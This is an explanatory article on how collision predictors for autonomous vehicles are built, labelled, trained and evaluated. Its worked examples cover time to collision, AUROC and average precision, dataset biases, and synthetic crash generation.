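# Learned perception and collision prediction in autonomous vehicles: how they are built, how they fail and how they are assessed

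## How a driving system perceives the road and predicts a collision

An autonomous vehicle can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. To do so, it needs current information about where the lanes run, what stands or moves nearby, and what may soon cross its path. The perception system produces this information. Early versions relied on hand-designed filters and image features. *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD* (Mustajbasic, 2026) explains that these worked well in restricted settings but handled the variety of real traffic badly. Recent versions consist mostly of neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from many recorded examples.

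A collision predictor is a model that outputs the risk that the ego vehicle will be in a collision within a stated time, such as the next three seconds. The ego vehicle is the one that carries the sensors and whose safety is being assessed.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Many ordinary cars have cameras, radar and some form of collision predictor but still need a human driver. The engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, based on who has the job of driving, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Levels 1 and 2, the software controls speed, steering or both, while the human must watch the road throughout. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, states that at these levels you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".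 At Levels 3 to 5, the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may ask the human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback but works only inside its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits.

Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking fall outside this scheme because they act only briefly and do not change the driver's role. The chart in SAE Update (2022), the society's magazine, lists them under Level 0, so a car with excellent emergency braking may have no driving automation. But at Levels 3 to 5, avoiding crashes is part of the system's function.

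### From sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 8 metres per second (18 mph) past a parked van when a woman walks out from behind the van, 12 metres ahead, to cross the road. The time to collision (TTC), meaning the time until the two would touch if both kept their present speed and direction, is 1.5 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 4.6 metres, so the brakes must act within about 0.9 seconds of her appearing to avoid hitting her.

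A modular system divides this job among separate programs that run in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order as perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning of the vehicle's own path, and control of steering, throttle and brakes.

Perception starts with three kinds of sensor. A camera gives a dense colour image, in which the woman first appears as a sleeve and a shoe at the edge of the van. The camera doesn't measure distance directly, so a network has to estimate it from the image, and darkness, glare and bad weather degrade the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives accurate distances by day or night, but few pulses land on a small or distant object, and heavy weather interferes. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed. It works in rain and darkness, but its data are sparse and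 contain false echoes. It also measures speed only along its line of sight, so it detects almost no speed from a person walking straight across the road.

Combining the three sensors requires precise alignment in space and time. Mustajbasic shows a scene in which a lidar beam passes over the head of a pedestrian who is fully visible to the camera, because the two sensors sit at different points on the car. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses all three sensors and a detailed stored map. The company argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale.

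Next, a detection network marks each object with a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The half-hidden woman might score 0.4. If the system passes on only objects that score above 0.5, the later programs receive no information about her. This is a missed detection, which means that the perception system fails to report a real object.

Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into one moving object and estimates its speed, but an accurate estimate takes time. If the sensors deliver data ten times a second and each reading of the pedestrian's position is off by about 10 centimetres, the speed computed from two consecutive readings is off by about 1.4 metres per second, roughly her walking pace. Half a second of readings cuts the error to about 0.3 metres per second but takes more than half of the time available. Tracking can also fail when an object's class keeps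 changing, as it did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The forecasting program then estimates how likely she is to keep walking, to stop and to step back. The planner generates candidate paths and scores each one for collisions, traffic rules, comfort and progress. Here full braking in the lane should score best. The control program turns that path into brake pressure.

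In a very similar case in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old who had crossed between stopped vehicles near a school. According to the preliminary findings of the US crash investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, and the child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car's system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. By Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

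That comparison starts both drivers from the same situation, so it cannot show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into this question with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which concerns whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. At 5 metres per second instead of 8, the car in the invented scene would have about 2 seconds to start braking rather than 0.9. A predictor that rates the parked van itself as a risk can gain that time by letting the car slow down before anyone appears.

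### Ways of representing the scene

A scene representation is the internal description of the surroundings that a model computes from sensor data. The modular chain above uses the oldest kind, a list of objects with positions and speeds. The list is compact and easy to read, but it works poorly for things that don't fit a standard class, such as debris or an unusual trailer.

A bird's-eye view (BEV) is a map seen from above and centred on the ego vehicle that puts data from all the sensors in one set of coordinates. An occupancy grid divides space into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied, now or at a stated future time. The grid can represent an object without classifying it, but in three dimensions, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight. Three-dimensional Gaussians avoid this growth by replacing the fixed cells with soft blobs whose position,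 size and shape the network adjusts, so the network does little computation for empty space.

Other representations describe elements and their relations rather than space. A scene graph has a node for each road user or lane and links for their interactions; *GraphAD* (2024) builds one into a planning network. A token is a vector inside a neural network that stands for one element, such as another road user or the planned path. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) describes a model called Drive-JEPA, which uses the features of a network trained on large amounts of video. The way a system estimates risk depends on the representation; it may check boxes for overlap, add up probabilities along the path or train another network on the tokens.

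### End-to-end planners

A modular system is weakest where one module passes its output to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers tune a detector to score well on detection, which is only loosely related to driving well, and that each hand-over discards information from the original sensor data. The 0.4 score for the woman behind the van is an example of this loss.

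An end-to-end planner is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. The term once meant a single network that turned camera pixels into a steering angle, but most current research planners have distinct internal components. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, UniAD. It has components for a bird's-eye view, detection and tracking, mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning, which pass learned features to one another. In the van scene, a token for a possible pedestrian can reach the planning component along with its uncertainty, and the planner can change the car's path or speed in response.

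Training relies mainly on imitation. It penalises the network for the distance between its path and the one a human driver took in the recording, and for coming too close to another road user. Because the whole network learns together, the error from a bad plan can also correct the detection step that caused it. The recordings contain few near-collisions, however. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason such planners still produce colliding paths in tests. Guan and colleagues add that failures are harder to trace than in a modular system, and that a network can learn shortcuts, such as extending the car's present motion while making little use of the cameras.

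Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as firms developing them, and reports a Waymo executive's view that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo competes with all three, so its judgment is not neutral. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a partly end-to-end design, in which the components exchange learned features and train together. But the model also outputs explicit objects and road layout, and a separate program uses such outputs to check each planned path before the car follows it.

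### Three uses of a collision predictor

In driver assistance, a collision predictor has to warn the driver early enough to react. It also has to predict what the driver will do without a warning, because a driver who has already seen a pedestrian and is moving to brake needs no alarm. If the alarm sounds every few minutes, people learn to ignore it.

In a driverless car, the predictor scores the car's own plan. The intended path is known, so there is less to predict, and the output goes to another program that can brake or choose a different path. Xiong and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, RiskMonitor, which takes tokens from an existing planner, one for the plan and one for each nearby road user, and estimates whether the plan will lead to a collision, without changing the planner.

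Engineers also run predictors over recorded driving to find dangerous scenes for testing and training. Waymo's model for this purpose, the Critic, flags poor driving of every sort. A tool that works on recordings does not have to run in real time and, unlike a predictor in a moving car, can use what happened after the moment in question. A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, but a scene the tool misses may never be reviewed.

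### Measuring a predictor

In an example set of 1,000 moments of recorded driving, 80 would be followed by a collision and 920 would not. A predictor gives each moment a score, and an alarm sounds if the score is above a chosen threshold.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 46 | 106 |
| No alarm | 20 | 874 | 894 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which papers usually call recall, is the share of real dangers that the predictor flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments that it flags, here 46 of 920, or 5%. Even at 5%, a model that scores two moments a second would flag about 360 safe moments in an hour of uneventful driving, so some studies count false alarms per hour instead, usually after merging neighbouring flags into one event. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, in this case 60 of 106,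 or 57%.

Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous moments are. If only 8 of the 1,000 moments were dangerous, the predictor, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, would catch 6 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so its precision would drop to 11%.

All these figures are for one threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but raises more false alarms, so researchers also use measures that cover every threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The 80 dangerous and 920 safe moments in the table form 80 × 920 = 73,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means the predictor orders 66,240 of them correctly. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however rare danger is.

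Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all detection rates. To calculate it, evaluators rank the moments from highest to lowest score and average the precision at the rank of each dangerous moment. With three dangerous moments ranked 1st, 2nd and 5th, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.6, and AP is 0.87. Guessing gives an AP about equal to the share of dangerous moments, here 0.08, so AP figures from datasets with different shares are not comparable.

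AUROC and AP can rank two predictors in opposite orders. Xiong and colleagues tested several predictors on plans from the VAD planner, about 8% of which came too close to another road user. A simple rule, which checks whether the forecast positions of other road users overlap the plan, reached an AUROC of 0.72 and an AP of 0.38. A small network that takes only the plan's own token as input reached a higher AUROC, 0.77, but a lower AP, 0.20. The rule is usually right when it finds an overlap, which raises its AP. It gives every other plan a score of zero, so it cannot distinguish the fairly risky ones from the safe ones, which lowers its AUROC. The rule is therefore the better choice for an alarm that must rarely be wrong.

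### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the figures above come from open-loop tests, in which the model runs on recorded driving and its output does not change what happens next. Suppose the van scene is a recording in which a human driver braked in time. A planner under test might propose to drive straight through the pedestrian. The test scores the path as bad, but the next image still comes from the human's braking car. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car.

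Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they suit testing whether a predictor raises an alarm at the right moments, but they cannot show whether the alarm would have prevented the crash. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they also hide how a planner's small errors build up, as when a car drifts slightly, reaches positions that no recording contains, and drifts further. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews an analysis of this problem by Dauner and colleagues, who found that the distance between planned and recorded paths does not predict how well a planner drives when it controls the car.

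In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what its sensors record next. In NeuroNCAP, the simulator that Xiong and colleagues used, the planner receives sensor data and outputs a path, a model of the car's motion moves the car a short way along it, and a neural network trained on real recordings renders the sensor data from the new position. This cycle repeats until the car hits something or the scene ends. Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners, uses the CARLA simulator and 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation.

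Some tests, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM uses real sensor recordings to score a planned path for safety as well as similarity to the human's path, but the other road users do not react to the planned path. Guan and colleagues list three problems with full closed-loop simulation: simulated sensor data differ from real data, results vary between runs, and computing costs are high.

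## Deciding what counts as a collision and collecting examples

Engineers train and test a collision predictor on moments of driving that people or programs have labelled dangerous or safe. To label them, someone has to decide whose collisions count, how far ahead the predictor should look, how narrow a gap counts as a failure, and how to treat crashes that a driver avoided at the last moment. The same network will raise alarms at different times if it is trained on labels based on different decisions.

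### Whose collision counts

Most public collections of crash videos come from dashcams, which film every crash in view, including many that never threatened the car carrying the camera. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) reviewed three widely used collections and marked whether the filming car was involved in each accident.

| Dataset | Accidents involving the filming car | Other accidents in view | Share not involving the filming car | Clips of normal driving |
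|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92% | 301 |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 44% | 0 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40% | 0 |

A model trained on DAD as published learns mostly to recognise a crash somewhere ahead. That might be useful in a traffic-control centre, but in a car it sets off the alarm for a crash two lanes over. The re-annotation comes from Nexar, a dashcam company with a competing dataset, which gave it a reason to find fault with the older ones. However, Nexar released its annotations, so anyone can check them against the videos. The corrected sets are also small. DAD has only 13 accidents left, so missing one lowers the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

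As the last column shows, DoTA and DADA-2000 contain only accidents, so nobody can measure false alarms on them alone. Goldshmidt and colleagues made safe clips by taking the first four seconds of videos in which the danger came late. That gave them 40 safe clips for DoTA against 327 dangerous ones, and on that mixture, random guessing reaches an average precision of about 0.89.

Nexar's own public dataset has 1,500 videos, half of them dangerous. Every dangerous one involves the filming car, but the dataset has a different gap. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, kept only events in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the filming car and the other party was a car or truck, which excluded pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and fixed objects. A network trained on this set gets no examples like the woman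 stepping out from behind the van, and the BADAS network trained on it detected a smaller share of events with people on foot or on two wheels.

Deciding which collisions to count for a driverless car also involves fault. *AETHER* (2026) describes a closed-loop test bed in which four planners drove through reconstructed scenes. When the surrounding cars simply replayed their recorded motion, the planners had 200 collisions with vehicles in which the planner was not at fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Abrupt braking explains few of them, since the planner's car had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases. The replayed cars drove into it because they could not react. When the surrounding cars were able to react, the rate of these collisions fell by 28 percentage points. The rate of collisions that were the planner's fault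 rose by 4 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A predictor trained on the replayed crashes would learn that driving more slowly than the recorded human is dangerous.

### How far ahead, and how close

A moment counts as dangerous if the collision happens within a set time, called the horizon. Published horizons range from half a second to five seconds. Moura and colleagues score predictors at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, label the whole five seconds before the event as time to warn, and add an earlier "observe" label for moments when a hazard is visible but the evidence is too weak for an alarm.

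A long horizon allows earlier warnings, but it also means labeling many moments as dangerous when nothing in the picture points to a crash. Five seconds before impact, the other car may still be around the corner. Goldshmidt and colleagues tried three label windows on the same network and chose 1.5 seconds. Widening the window from one second to two raised the detection rate from 90% to 96% but lowered precision from 79% to 74%.

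Datasets also differ in when they mark the start of danger. In DADA-2000 it starts when the other vehicle first appears, in DoTA when an annotator judges the accident inevitable, and in DAD when somebody starts to behave abnormally. If a car is in plain view for ten seconds and swerves across in the last second, DADA-2000 records ten seconds of danger and DoTA about one. Wang and colleagues pooled these three datasets with Nexar's and needed a different procedure for each. DAD had no usable starting time, so it supplies no "observe" moments, and a network could wrongly learn that footage like DAD's never contains them.

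A network can also score well on DAD by learning how clips end, because the accident always comes in the final ten frames, as *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) points out. For their test set, Moura and colleagues gave each safe video a made-up event time near its middle and cut it in the same way as the dangerous ones.

When a program computes the label from positions, instead of a person judging it from video, the label depends on clearance. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a typical method. The program moves the ego vehicle's box along the planned path at each candidate speed and finds the smallest distance to any other road user's recorded motion. More than 1 metre counts as completely safe, less than 0.1 metres counts as a collision, and the score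 is linear in between. The horizon is 1 second for two of the planners tested, 2 seconds for a third, and 4 seconds on NAVSIM.

The graded score reduces a problem with any single cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.1 metres, passing a cyclist at 50 km/h with 20 centimetres to spare counts as a success, but if it is 1 metre, ordinary driving down a narrow street of parked cars counts as repeated failure. Changing the cut-off also changes a monitor's measured performance. The graded score still treats a parked lorry and a child on a scooter alike.

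### Near-misses

Of the 750 dangerous videos in the Nexar dataset, 400 show collisions and 350 show near-collisions, which Moura and colleagues define only as a close call between the filming car and somebody else. Both count as positive examples, on the argument that the two kinds of video often look the same until the last second, when one driver brakes in time and the other doesn't. If near-collisions counted as safe, the network would learn that a car pulling out across the lane is harmless whenever the driver reacts quickly enough.

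A predictor trained this way estimates the chance of an event that ends in a crash or an emergency manoeuvre, which will be well above the chance of a crash alone. This estimate is more useful for a warning system, because the warning is meant to prompt the manoeuvre. But the score is not a crash probability, and adding it up over a fleet's mileage would not give a valid forecast of injuries. The score also depends on what the annotators considered a close call, which may differ between teams.

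### Time to collision and its weak points

Traffic engineers were dealing with the shortage of crashes decades before anyone trained a network on them. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, trace the idea to General Motors, which in 1968 popularised the study of traffic conflicts in place of accidents alone. A number that stands in for crash risk in this way is a surrogate safety measure. The best known is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972. For one car following another in a lane:

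TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds. If the car behind is no faster, the TTC is infinite. For road users who are not in the same lane, it is also infinite if their predicted positions never touch. The calculation needs no training data and anyone can check it by hand.

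Most of the problems with time to collision (TTC) come from its assumption that speeds stay constant. Two cars travelling 15 metres apart at 100 km/h on a motorway have an infinite TTC, although the driver behind has about half a second to respond to anything the car in front does. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, TTC falls to 2 seconds after one second and to 0.9 seconds half a second later. Another surrogate, time headway, is the gap divided by the following car's speed. Here it is 0.54 seconds, so it would have flagged the pair before the front car braked.

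Time to collision (TTC) is less reliable at junctions. Suppose two cars on crossing roads will reach the same point 3.0 and 3.3 seconds from now. If the calculation treats each car as a point, they never touch, and the TTC is infinite for what may be a serious near-miss. Westhofen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on TTC alone at urban junctions. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the next entering it, can detect such near-misses, but only after both have passed. A predictive version compares the expected arrival times, which here are 0.3 seconds apart. Modelling the cars' real shapes also helps, as does checking many possible paths for each car, although checking more paths produces more alarms about paths that nobody takes.

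*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises time-based measures of pedestrian risk for treating only vehicles on a collision course as critical. A child standing at the kerb has an infinite time to collision (TTC) until the child starts walking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, argue more broadly that TTC reduces a two-dimensional problem to the closing of a single gap. They propose measuring the acceleration that the two road users would jointly need to avoid each other.

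TTC also needs a threshold, and a fixed one can be badly wrong because the time a car needs to avoid a collision depends on its speed. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenes written by language models, counts a TTC below 0.5 seconds as unsafe, one below 1.0 second as a near-miss, and anything longer as safe.

### How much warning the brakes need

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. To stop before a stationary object, it must start braking at least that far away. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the TTC at that moment, which is v/2a. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared:

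- At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the car needs 16 metres and a TTC of 1.16 seconds.
- At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), it needs 64 metres and a TTC of 2.31 seconds.

Doubling a car's speed doubles the time it needs to brake and quadruples the distance. Under AgentDrive's thresholds, a car approaching a stationary object at 50 km/h counts as safe 1.1 seconds before impact, although braking at this rate can no longer prevent the collision.

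UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, uses the same expression. Its text, in the legal database Lexploria, requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in front if the other car holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the TTC when its tyre enters the lane is above a limit. The limit is the difference in speed divided by (2 × 6 metres per second squared), plus 0.35 seconds for the system to respond. For a difference of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.51 seconds.

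Human judgement is another standard for how early a prediction should come. For the BADAS work, ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates watched videos of 726 events involving the filming car and marked when they would have started to act. The median was 1.70 seconds before the collision, and 90% of the marks fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop from 73 km/h in that median time if the brakes respond instantly. From 100 km/h, it would still hit a stationary object at just over 50 km/h. A predictor that only matches careful humans is therefore early enough for most city driving but too late to avoid a stopped lorry on a motorway.

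The comparison is rough. The annotators' lead is measured to the actual impact, while TTC is calculated as if nobody changes speed, so the two differ whenever a driver in the video had already begun to brake. Most of the other vehicles were presumably moving too, which lowers the closing speed. The lead also depends on how the ten annotators' marks are combined. The company used the median mark for the BADAS work, but for its public dataset Moura and colleagues used the second-latest, to reduce the influence of annotators who saw danger very early. The average lead in that dataset is 1.6 seconds.

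Instead of using a fixed TTC threshold, an engineer can compare the deceleration the car needs with the hardest braking available on that road. If the car ahead is moving at a steady speed, the needed deceleration is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. Dividing that by the hardest available braking gives what Westhofen and colleagues list as the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. The car at 50 km/h with a 16-metre gap scores 1.0 if its tyres can deliver 6 metres per second squared, and 1.5 on a wet road where they can deliver only 4.

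### Risk measures learned from ordinary driving

All these formulas leave out most of what a driver knows about a situation. Two cars 4 metres apart at equal speeds have an infinite TTC whether they are queuing at walking pace or driving on a motorway. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, try to capture the difference using the distances that people normally keep. Their Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure is a network that learns from recordings of ordinary driving, without crash labels, how spacing varies with circumstances such as the two vehicles' speeds and relative motion. It rates a gap as risky if it is unusually small for those circumstances.

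The rarity of a gap can be expressed as the number of encounters, under the same conditions, needed for an even chance of seeing one at least as small. If only one in 1,000 encounters has a gap that small, the number is about 700. A four-metre gap would be very common in a queue, but at 100 km/h it might take a million encounters to see one, so it gets a far higher score even though neither car is closing on the other.

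Jiao and colleagues tested the measure on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version that used only the vehicles' current motion had an area under the precision-recall curve (nearly the same as average precision) of 0.9 and a median warning time of 2.6 seconds. Adding more context improved the results.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) objects that the scores from this whole family of methods depend on the modeller's assumptions and that nobody has calibrated them against collisions. A situation can be unusual without being dangerous, or the reverse. On a road where everybody tailgates, a short gap is normal and scores low, while a driver who squeezes slowly past a badly parked van does something rare but fairly safe. The test on real crashes partly answers the objection by showing that the score rises before crashes, but the same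 score can still mean different things in cities where people drive differently.

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) uses context differently. Its measure, FutureRisk, estimates how much time would be safe in the given situation and scores a path by how closely, and for how long, it approaches that limit. Two paths that both avoid a crash can therefore get different scores. On two sets of simulated driving, FutureRisk matched the collision labels better than existing surrogates did, and it showed differences between four planners that did not appear in their collision counts.

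Every measure in this group takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so none can make up for a missed detection.

### Finding rare events in recorded driving

Dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving recordings. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study in which 11 kinds of rare scene, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles. Nobody can watch that much video, so every collection method begins with a filter, which affects which examples are collected.

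The simplest way to find candidate clips is to detect abrupt motion. Nexar's cameras save a video when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these clips. A collision nearly always triggers a recording, but a near-miss does so only if the driver reacted, so the set lacks cases in which a driver looking at a phone missed a cyclist by luck. The safe clips are also unusual, because abrupt motion triggered those recordings too.

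A second approach is to use an earlier model to find examples. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, ran the first BADAS model over millions of unlabelled drives and sent every clip above a risk threshold to professional annotators, who confirmed or rejected it. Rejected clips that the model had confidently flagged were added to the training data as safe examples, to reduce similar errors in the next version. The number of labelled videos rose from 40,000 to 178,500.

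Most of that growth is in examples without a crash or a near-crash. The larger set has 24,100 positive videos, up from 20,000, along with 119,500 negatives and 34,900 hard-braking events, which now have their own category. The search more than quadrupled the data but increased the number of dangerous cases by only about a fifth. The added examples are useful for reducing false alarms, but the small increase in positives shows how few new crashes even a fleet of this size supplies.

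This bias arises because a model only brings up scenes that it already scores as risky. If it fails to recognise deer at dusk, the clips with deer score below the threshold, no annotator reviews them, and the next model has the same weakness. The Nexar team tried to get around this with Atlas, a searchable index of its road footage, which let them search directly for animals, night-time junctions, snow, fog and other underrepresented categories. This only helps with gaps that somebody has thought of and that the index can recognise. A team can estimate what is still missed by having annotators also review a random sample of the clips that the model scored low, but near-misses are so rare that the sample has to be very large to contain even one.

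Surrogate measures can also serve as the filter. TTC is quick enough to run over a large set of motorway recordings, but it returns mostly car-following cases, for the reasons above. Xiong, Wang and colleagues compute a detailed risk score, based on where a driver expects to go and how severe a collision there would be, and train a network to reproduce it in one pass. On a dataset called FLUID, their network reached an AUROC of 0.79. This avoids manual labels and slow frame-by-frame calculation, but the network can be no better than the risk formula used to train it.

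### Staged and synthetic collisions

Engineers can also stage dangerous situations on a closed track, by driving at a soft dummy or having a professional driver cut in at a chosen distance, and they know the exact position of everything throughout. They get few examples for the money, however, and Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* that recreating dangerous situations carries physical risk and raises ethical problems. The examples are also too tidy, because the dummy follows a programmed path, the track is mostly empty, and the people taking part know what is about to happen. A camera network trained on such footage may learn to recognise the dummy instead of the signs of a coming collision.

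Synthetic collisions avoid the physical risk. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) built the COLLIDE dataset by turning crash-free recordings into crashes. They cut nuScenes, a public set of 20-second urban driving scenes, into clips of 4.5 to 9 seconds. For each clip they chose a moment of impact and one of five collision types, such as a rear-end crash or a left turn across oncoming traffic. The type sets the angle between the two cars, about 0 degrees for a rear-end crash and 180 for a head-on one, which determines where the other car must be at impact.

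A program then draws a smooth path for the other car from its recorded position to that point. The path is a fifth-degree polynomial in time, whose six coefficients are just enough to match position, speed and acceleration at both ends. If the path leaves the road or hits a third vehicle, the program discards the scene. This gave 8,586 collisions, balanced across the five types and the time remaining before impact.

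COLLIDE divides its crashes evenly among five types, but real crashes aren't evenly divided, so a predictor trained on COLLIDE alone would misjudge how common each type is. The other car steers smoothly into the ego vehicle, with none of the late braking or swerving of a real crash, and the ego vehicle never reacts. A network could learn to treat that smooth curve as the sign of danger. The dataset consists of motion paths rather than images, so it can train a predictor that works on tracked objects, but training one that works on camera video would require rendering the paths first.

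Wang, Lan and colleagues generate collisions from text descriptions. A language model turns each description into a structured list of vehicles with positions, speeds and actions, and a second network turns the list into motion on a real road map. A rule-based filter keeps the scenes in which vehicles stay in their lanes and the ego vehicle is hit. Another check tries a fixed set of possible ego paths, distilled from 700,000 recorded ones, and discards any scene in which every path ends in a crash. After a manual review, 1,902 collisions remained. Discarding unavoidable crashes makes sense for training a planner, which can learn nothing from a crash it could not have avoided. But it also removes some of the most dangerous scenes, so a predictor trained on the rest has no examples in which the only useful response is to brake and reduce the impact.

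Simulators can supply images as well as motion. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) introduces CARLA-Collide, a large set of crashes from the CARLA simulator, and pairs it with Real-Collide, a set of real dashcam videos, to test whether what a model learns from simulated crashes transfers to real driving footage.

Which crashes a generator produces matters as much as how real they look. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two kinds of added training scene using closed-loop NeuroNCAP tests. Hostile scenes that were not aimed at any particular planner cut the collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, from 28.0% to 19.1%, but left another, DiffusionDrive, at 38.8%, no better than its original 37.5%. Scenes optimised to target each planner's own failures cut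 both rates by 16 to 18 percentage points. However, such a set covers the weaknesses of one planner at one time, so engineers have to generate it again when the planner changes. It also contains few of the dangers that planner already handles, which makes it a poor guide to how often dangers occur on the road.

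## Choosing a scene representation and training the predictor

Once engineers have labelled examples, they choose the predictor's input, which can be a list of tracked objects, a graph of their relations, an occupancy grid, the tokens inside a planner, or the camera video itself. The choice matters because training cannot recover information that an earlier stage discarded, such as the presence of a half-hidden woman whose detection score was too low to pass on.

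### Object lists and forecast paths

The simplest predictor needs no training. It is the overlap rule that Xiong and colleagues compared with RiskMonitor, and it works in four steps:

1. Take the planned position of the ego vehicle at every half-second up to three seconds ahead, and place a box 4.08 metres long and 1.85 metres wide there, pointing along the path.
2. For each road user, take the likeliest of its forecast paths and place its box at the position for the same moment.
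3. Measure how far the two boxes overlap, counting a 1-metre safety distance as part of the overlap.
4. Add up the overlaps over all road users and all six moments.

In the van scene, the car is moving at 8 metres per second and the woman appears 12 metres ahead. Suppose she is 3 metres to the right of the car's centre line, and the forecasting program gives a 55% chance that she stops there and a 45% chance that she keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second. If she keeps walking, she will be in front of the car when it arrives 1.5 seconds later. But the rule uses only the most likely path, where she stops well clear of the car, so the risk score is zero.

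The Gaussian-mixture version uses all the forecast paths. It puts a bell-shaped spread around each forecast position, to allow for error, and weights it by the probability of that path. For one road user at one moment:

chance of contact = sum over paths of (probability of the path × share of its spread that falls inside the ego vehicle's box)

Xiong and colleagues set the spread's standard deviation to half the car's width, 0.93 metres, at the first half-second, and let it grow to 2.27 metres at three seconds. For the woman, this gives an 11% chance of contact at 1.5 seconds, 12% at 2.0 seconds and under 1% at each of the other moments. The program multiplies together the chances of avoiding contact at each moment and subtracts the product from one, which gives a risk of 22%. If there are several road users, it first combines their chances of contact at each moment in the same way.

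This estimate is better than zero but still too low, since the forecast put 45% on a path that ends in a collision. The spread is wide compared with the car, so much of the probability falls beside the car even when the forecast is exactly right. The multiplication pushes the estimate up too far, because it treats each moment as an independent chance of collision when it is the same woman throughout. The output is therefore useful for ranking plans by risk but is not a real probability. Adjusting the spread did little to help, with the AUROC on the planner UniAD staying between 0.74 and 0.77 over a sixteen-fold range of variances.

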